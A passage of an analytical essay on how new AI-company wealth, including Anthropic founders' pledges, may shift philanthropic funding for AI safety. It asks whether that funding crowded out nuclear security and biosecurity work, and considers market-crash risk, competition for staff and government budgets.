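These amounts change quickly. In January 2026, the founders were worth about $3.7 billion each, according to Fortune (2026), so their promise to give away 80% was worth about $21 billion. By November, it was worth more than five times as much. At November prices, a $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the combined value of the three Anthropic rows by about $3 billion, which is more than donors expect to commit to AI safety in 2026.

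A large fortune doesn't guarantee large donations. Reich pointed out that in earlier waves of wealth, rich people gave away only about 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year. At 1.5%, Ransohoff's $370 billion would provide $5.6 billion a year instead of $37 billion. Many employees may also use donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax benefit but let them wait indefinitely to choose a charity. Berger replied that these funds seem to pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich objected that some accounts pay out almost nothing, which such averages don't show.

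Most of the money will probably go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic's recent commitments include $50 million for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits and $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. If 5% of the new giving went to AI safety, the field would get $1.85 billion at Ransohoff's $37 billion a year, enough to double its 2026 funding. It would get $280 million at Reich's lower rate, or $140 million if share prices also halved.

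*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) gives a more detailed scenario, in which annual funding for AI safety rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders provide all the new money, and both start giving much more in the same year. In the model, the field can use only $920 million well in 2028, and about $20 billion builds up unspent by 2032.

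The model's starting figures are much too low. Donors expect to commit about $1.8 billion in 2026, which is more than four times the model's figure for 2027 and about twice its estimate of what the field can use in 2028. From the 2026 level, the jump to $6.84 billion would be less than fourfold. Chuzeville is still right to separate the money available from what the field can use. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world direct AI safety grants. To distribute $1.8 billion in a year, each would have to handle an average of $30 million to $60 million.

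### What a crash would do

AI safety suddenly lost a major donor in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's biggest backers. Some people had left their jobs to start safety organisations while his money was available, and then had to compete for much less funding. Todd found that Open Philanthropy's share of funding grew even larger afterwards.

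The new AI fortunes would add more donors but not much protection against a fall in AI shares. Coefficient Giving's money comes mostly from shares in Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is investing heavily in AI. TNW warns that if AI shares fall, there will be less money to keep AI companies in check just when this is most needed. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* makes a similar argument, but adds that AI shares might fall because the technology has turned out to be less powerful than investors hoped, in which case the danger would be smaller too.

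This example shows why the cause of a crash matters. Suppose donors who hold AI shares have an equal chance of having $10 billion after a boom or $2 billion after a crash, an average of $6 billion. If they sell the shares now, they will have $6 billion either way. The table counts each dollar spent after a boom as one unit of good and gives the average result in billions of units.

| What a dollar achieves after a crash | Donors keep AI shares | Donors sell now |
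|---|---|---|
| Twice as much, because AI has become more dangerous | 7 | 9 |
| Half as much, because AI has disappointed | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Selling doesn't change the average amount of money, but it changes the situations in which donors have it. The first row covers a crash that follows a serious AI accident, or one caused by high interest rates while AI keeps improving. The second covers a crash caused by disappointing technology. The example leaves out diminishing returns, which strengthen the case for selling because the first $2 billion probably does more good than the last.

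Many of the new donors can't sell their shares yet. Most Anthropic shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders must wait up to a year for some of theirs. Recipients can protect themselves with multi-year grants, such as those Coefficient Giving has made to Redwood Research and Epoch AI. Government funding would protect the field better, but the British and American safety bodies provide only about 5% of the outside total.

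### Whether AI took money from nuclear work

Crowding out means that money for one cause reduces the money available for another. The dates suggest that AI played only a small part in the fall in private funding for nuclear issues, even though AI safety funding grew enormously over the same period.

| Date | Change in nuclear funding | AI safety funding around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The Hewlett Foundation makes its last nuclear grants | $9 million a year in 2017 |
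| End of 2020 | The MacArthur Foundation decides to leave | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| 2022 | MacArthur makes its final grants | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Early 2024 | Private funding is down to about $30 million a year | Low hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024 |

Hewlett began its nuclear programme in 2008 and always meant it to be temporary, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). AI safety was such a small field when the programme ended that it could hardly have been the reason for ending it.

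MacArthur had supported work on international security since 1984. From 2015 to 2020 it gave just over $100 million to the nuclear field as one of its "big bets", or large, temporary programmes. MacArthur reviewed each bet partway through, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. The outside evaluation, *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), was ready in September 2020, and the foundation decided to leave the field a few months later. It then provided another $30 million to help the field adjust.

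Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, three members of MacArthur's staff, wrote that the foundation closed its nuclear programme because they "did not see a line of sight" to its ambitious goals in the time available. They didn't mention AI, and a foundation's own explanation might leave out an awkward reason. But Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that the foundation wound down four big bets within a few years, which suggests a general policy of ending them. MacArthur would very probably have left the nuclear field even if nobody had worried about AI.

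AI might still have stopped other donors from replacing MacArthur. Toma put private nuclear funding at about $47 million a year, including $15 million from MacArthur. Longview Philanthropy planned to give about $10 million a year, so she expected the total to settle at around $42 million. Todd's rough figure for early 2024 was $30 million, which is $12 million less than Toma expected. Longview may have given less than planned, other donors may have cut back, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

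The best evidence for crowding out comes from the comments on Todd's post. A reader asked why Open Philanthropy didn't double the funding for nuclear security, since this would barely affect its budget. Todd guessed that AI and the worst biological risks were still more pressing. He added that small grants in an unfamiliar field would take staff time from larger grants elsewhere. Todd wasn't speaking for the funder, but his answer describes how concern about AI could keep money from nuclear work without anyone cancelling a grant.

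Even if AI is the reason for all of the missing $12 million, that amount is less than 1% of what donors expect to commit to AI safety in 2026. But restoring it would increase the $30 million for nuclear organisations by 40%. The MacArthur Foundation found that many of the nuclear field's core organisations had made progress in securing new funding, and the Carnegie Corporation organised a group of donors that pledged up to $10.2 million, according to Inside Philanthropy.

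### Biosecurity grew alongside AI

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants provide a better test because the same organisation chooses between the two causes. If AI were taking money from biosecurity, biosecurity grants should have fallen, or at least grown much more slowly than AI grants. But the ratio between them changed little, with AI grants 5.6 times as large as biosecurity grants in 2024 and 5.4 times as large in 2025. If biosecurity grants continue at the pace of the first nine months of 2026, the ratio for the year will be about 5. The organisation is also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare.

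AI's share did grow before then. By rough estimates, grants for other extinction risks equalled about half of AI safety grants on average from 2022 to 2024, but only about a fifth in 2024 alone. A falling share doesn't mean that other fields lost money. If biosecurity had received a constant $30 million a year while AI funding rose from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024, biosecurity funding would have fallen from 65% of the AI figure to 18%.

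Biosecurity funding might have grown even faster if the funder's staff had been less busy with AI. But AI has also given donors a new reason to worry about pandemics. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which experts and superforecasters estimated that AI able to match top virologists on certain tests would make a human-caused epidemic five times as likely in a given year. Concern about AI may therefore have led to some of the biosecurity funding. The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger, but it rules out a simple transfer from one budget to the other.

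### Competition for people and attention

Two fields can share money more easily than people, because a donor with billions unspent can increase both budgets at once, while a researcher who moves from nuclear policy to AI leaves a vacancy.

Todd interviewed more than 25 people, mostly senior managers and researchers, around February 2024. He reported that many more people were working on AI safety than before, partly because organisations had moved staff from other work. Rethink Priorities, a research group that had worked on many causes, was starting an AI policy think tank. Todd estimated that at least 60% of the effective altruism movement's resources for catastrophic risks went to AI or related problems, and said that even people working on biological risks were focusing on how AI affects those risks. One reader complained that Todd's post was nearly all about AI and asked for news of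 other dangers.

Career advice encourages the same movement. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* tells suitable readers that directing AI safety grants may be their best way to have a social impact. It quotes a Coefficient Giving manager who says a new grantmaker would probably distribute more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the author, so the advice isn't independent. But if the manager is right, this suggests that the causes compete for staff rather than money.

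Higher pay could make the competition worse. Coefficient Giving encourages its AI recipients to offer higher salaries so they can attract the best people. That helps them compete with AI companies, but it probably also makes it harder for smaller fields to keep economists, policy experts and managers. Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" from nuclear work after MacArthur left. She blamed the loss of funding, not AI. Nobody seems to have counted how many nuclear specialists later took AI jobs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

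Berger said that the British and American government AI institutes have struggled to keep staff, which leaves donors paying for work that regulators might otherwise do. Private funding could make this worse if nonprofits hire the institutes' staff at higher salaries.

### Government budgets

Governments spend too little on AI safety for it to explain the recent cuts in other budgets. The main American AI safety body received $11 million in 2026. The National Nuclear Security Administration's nonproliferation account fell by about $210 million between 2024 and 2026, and American funding for global health security fell by about $84 million in a year. Even if Congress had taken the whole $11 million from one of these programmes, that would explain only about 5% of the nonproliferation cut or 13% of the health security cut.

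Other priorities are much more likely than AI risk to take money from work on other catastrophes. For 2027, NNSA requested $7.1 billion more for warheads but $23 million more for nonproliferation. The proposed increase for NIST's AI centre is less than 2% of the proposed cuts to the rest of NIST.

AI safety could still take money from programmes on other risks if governments began to spend billions on it from fixed science or security budgets. At today's funding levels, the more immediate risk to those programmes is that ministers and legislators will give them less time.
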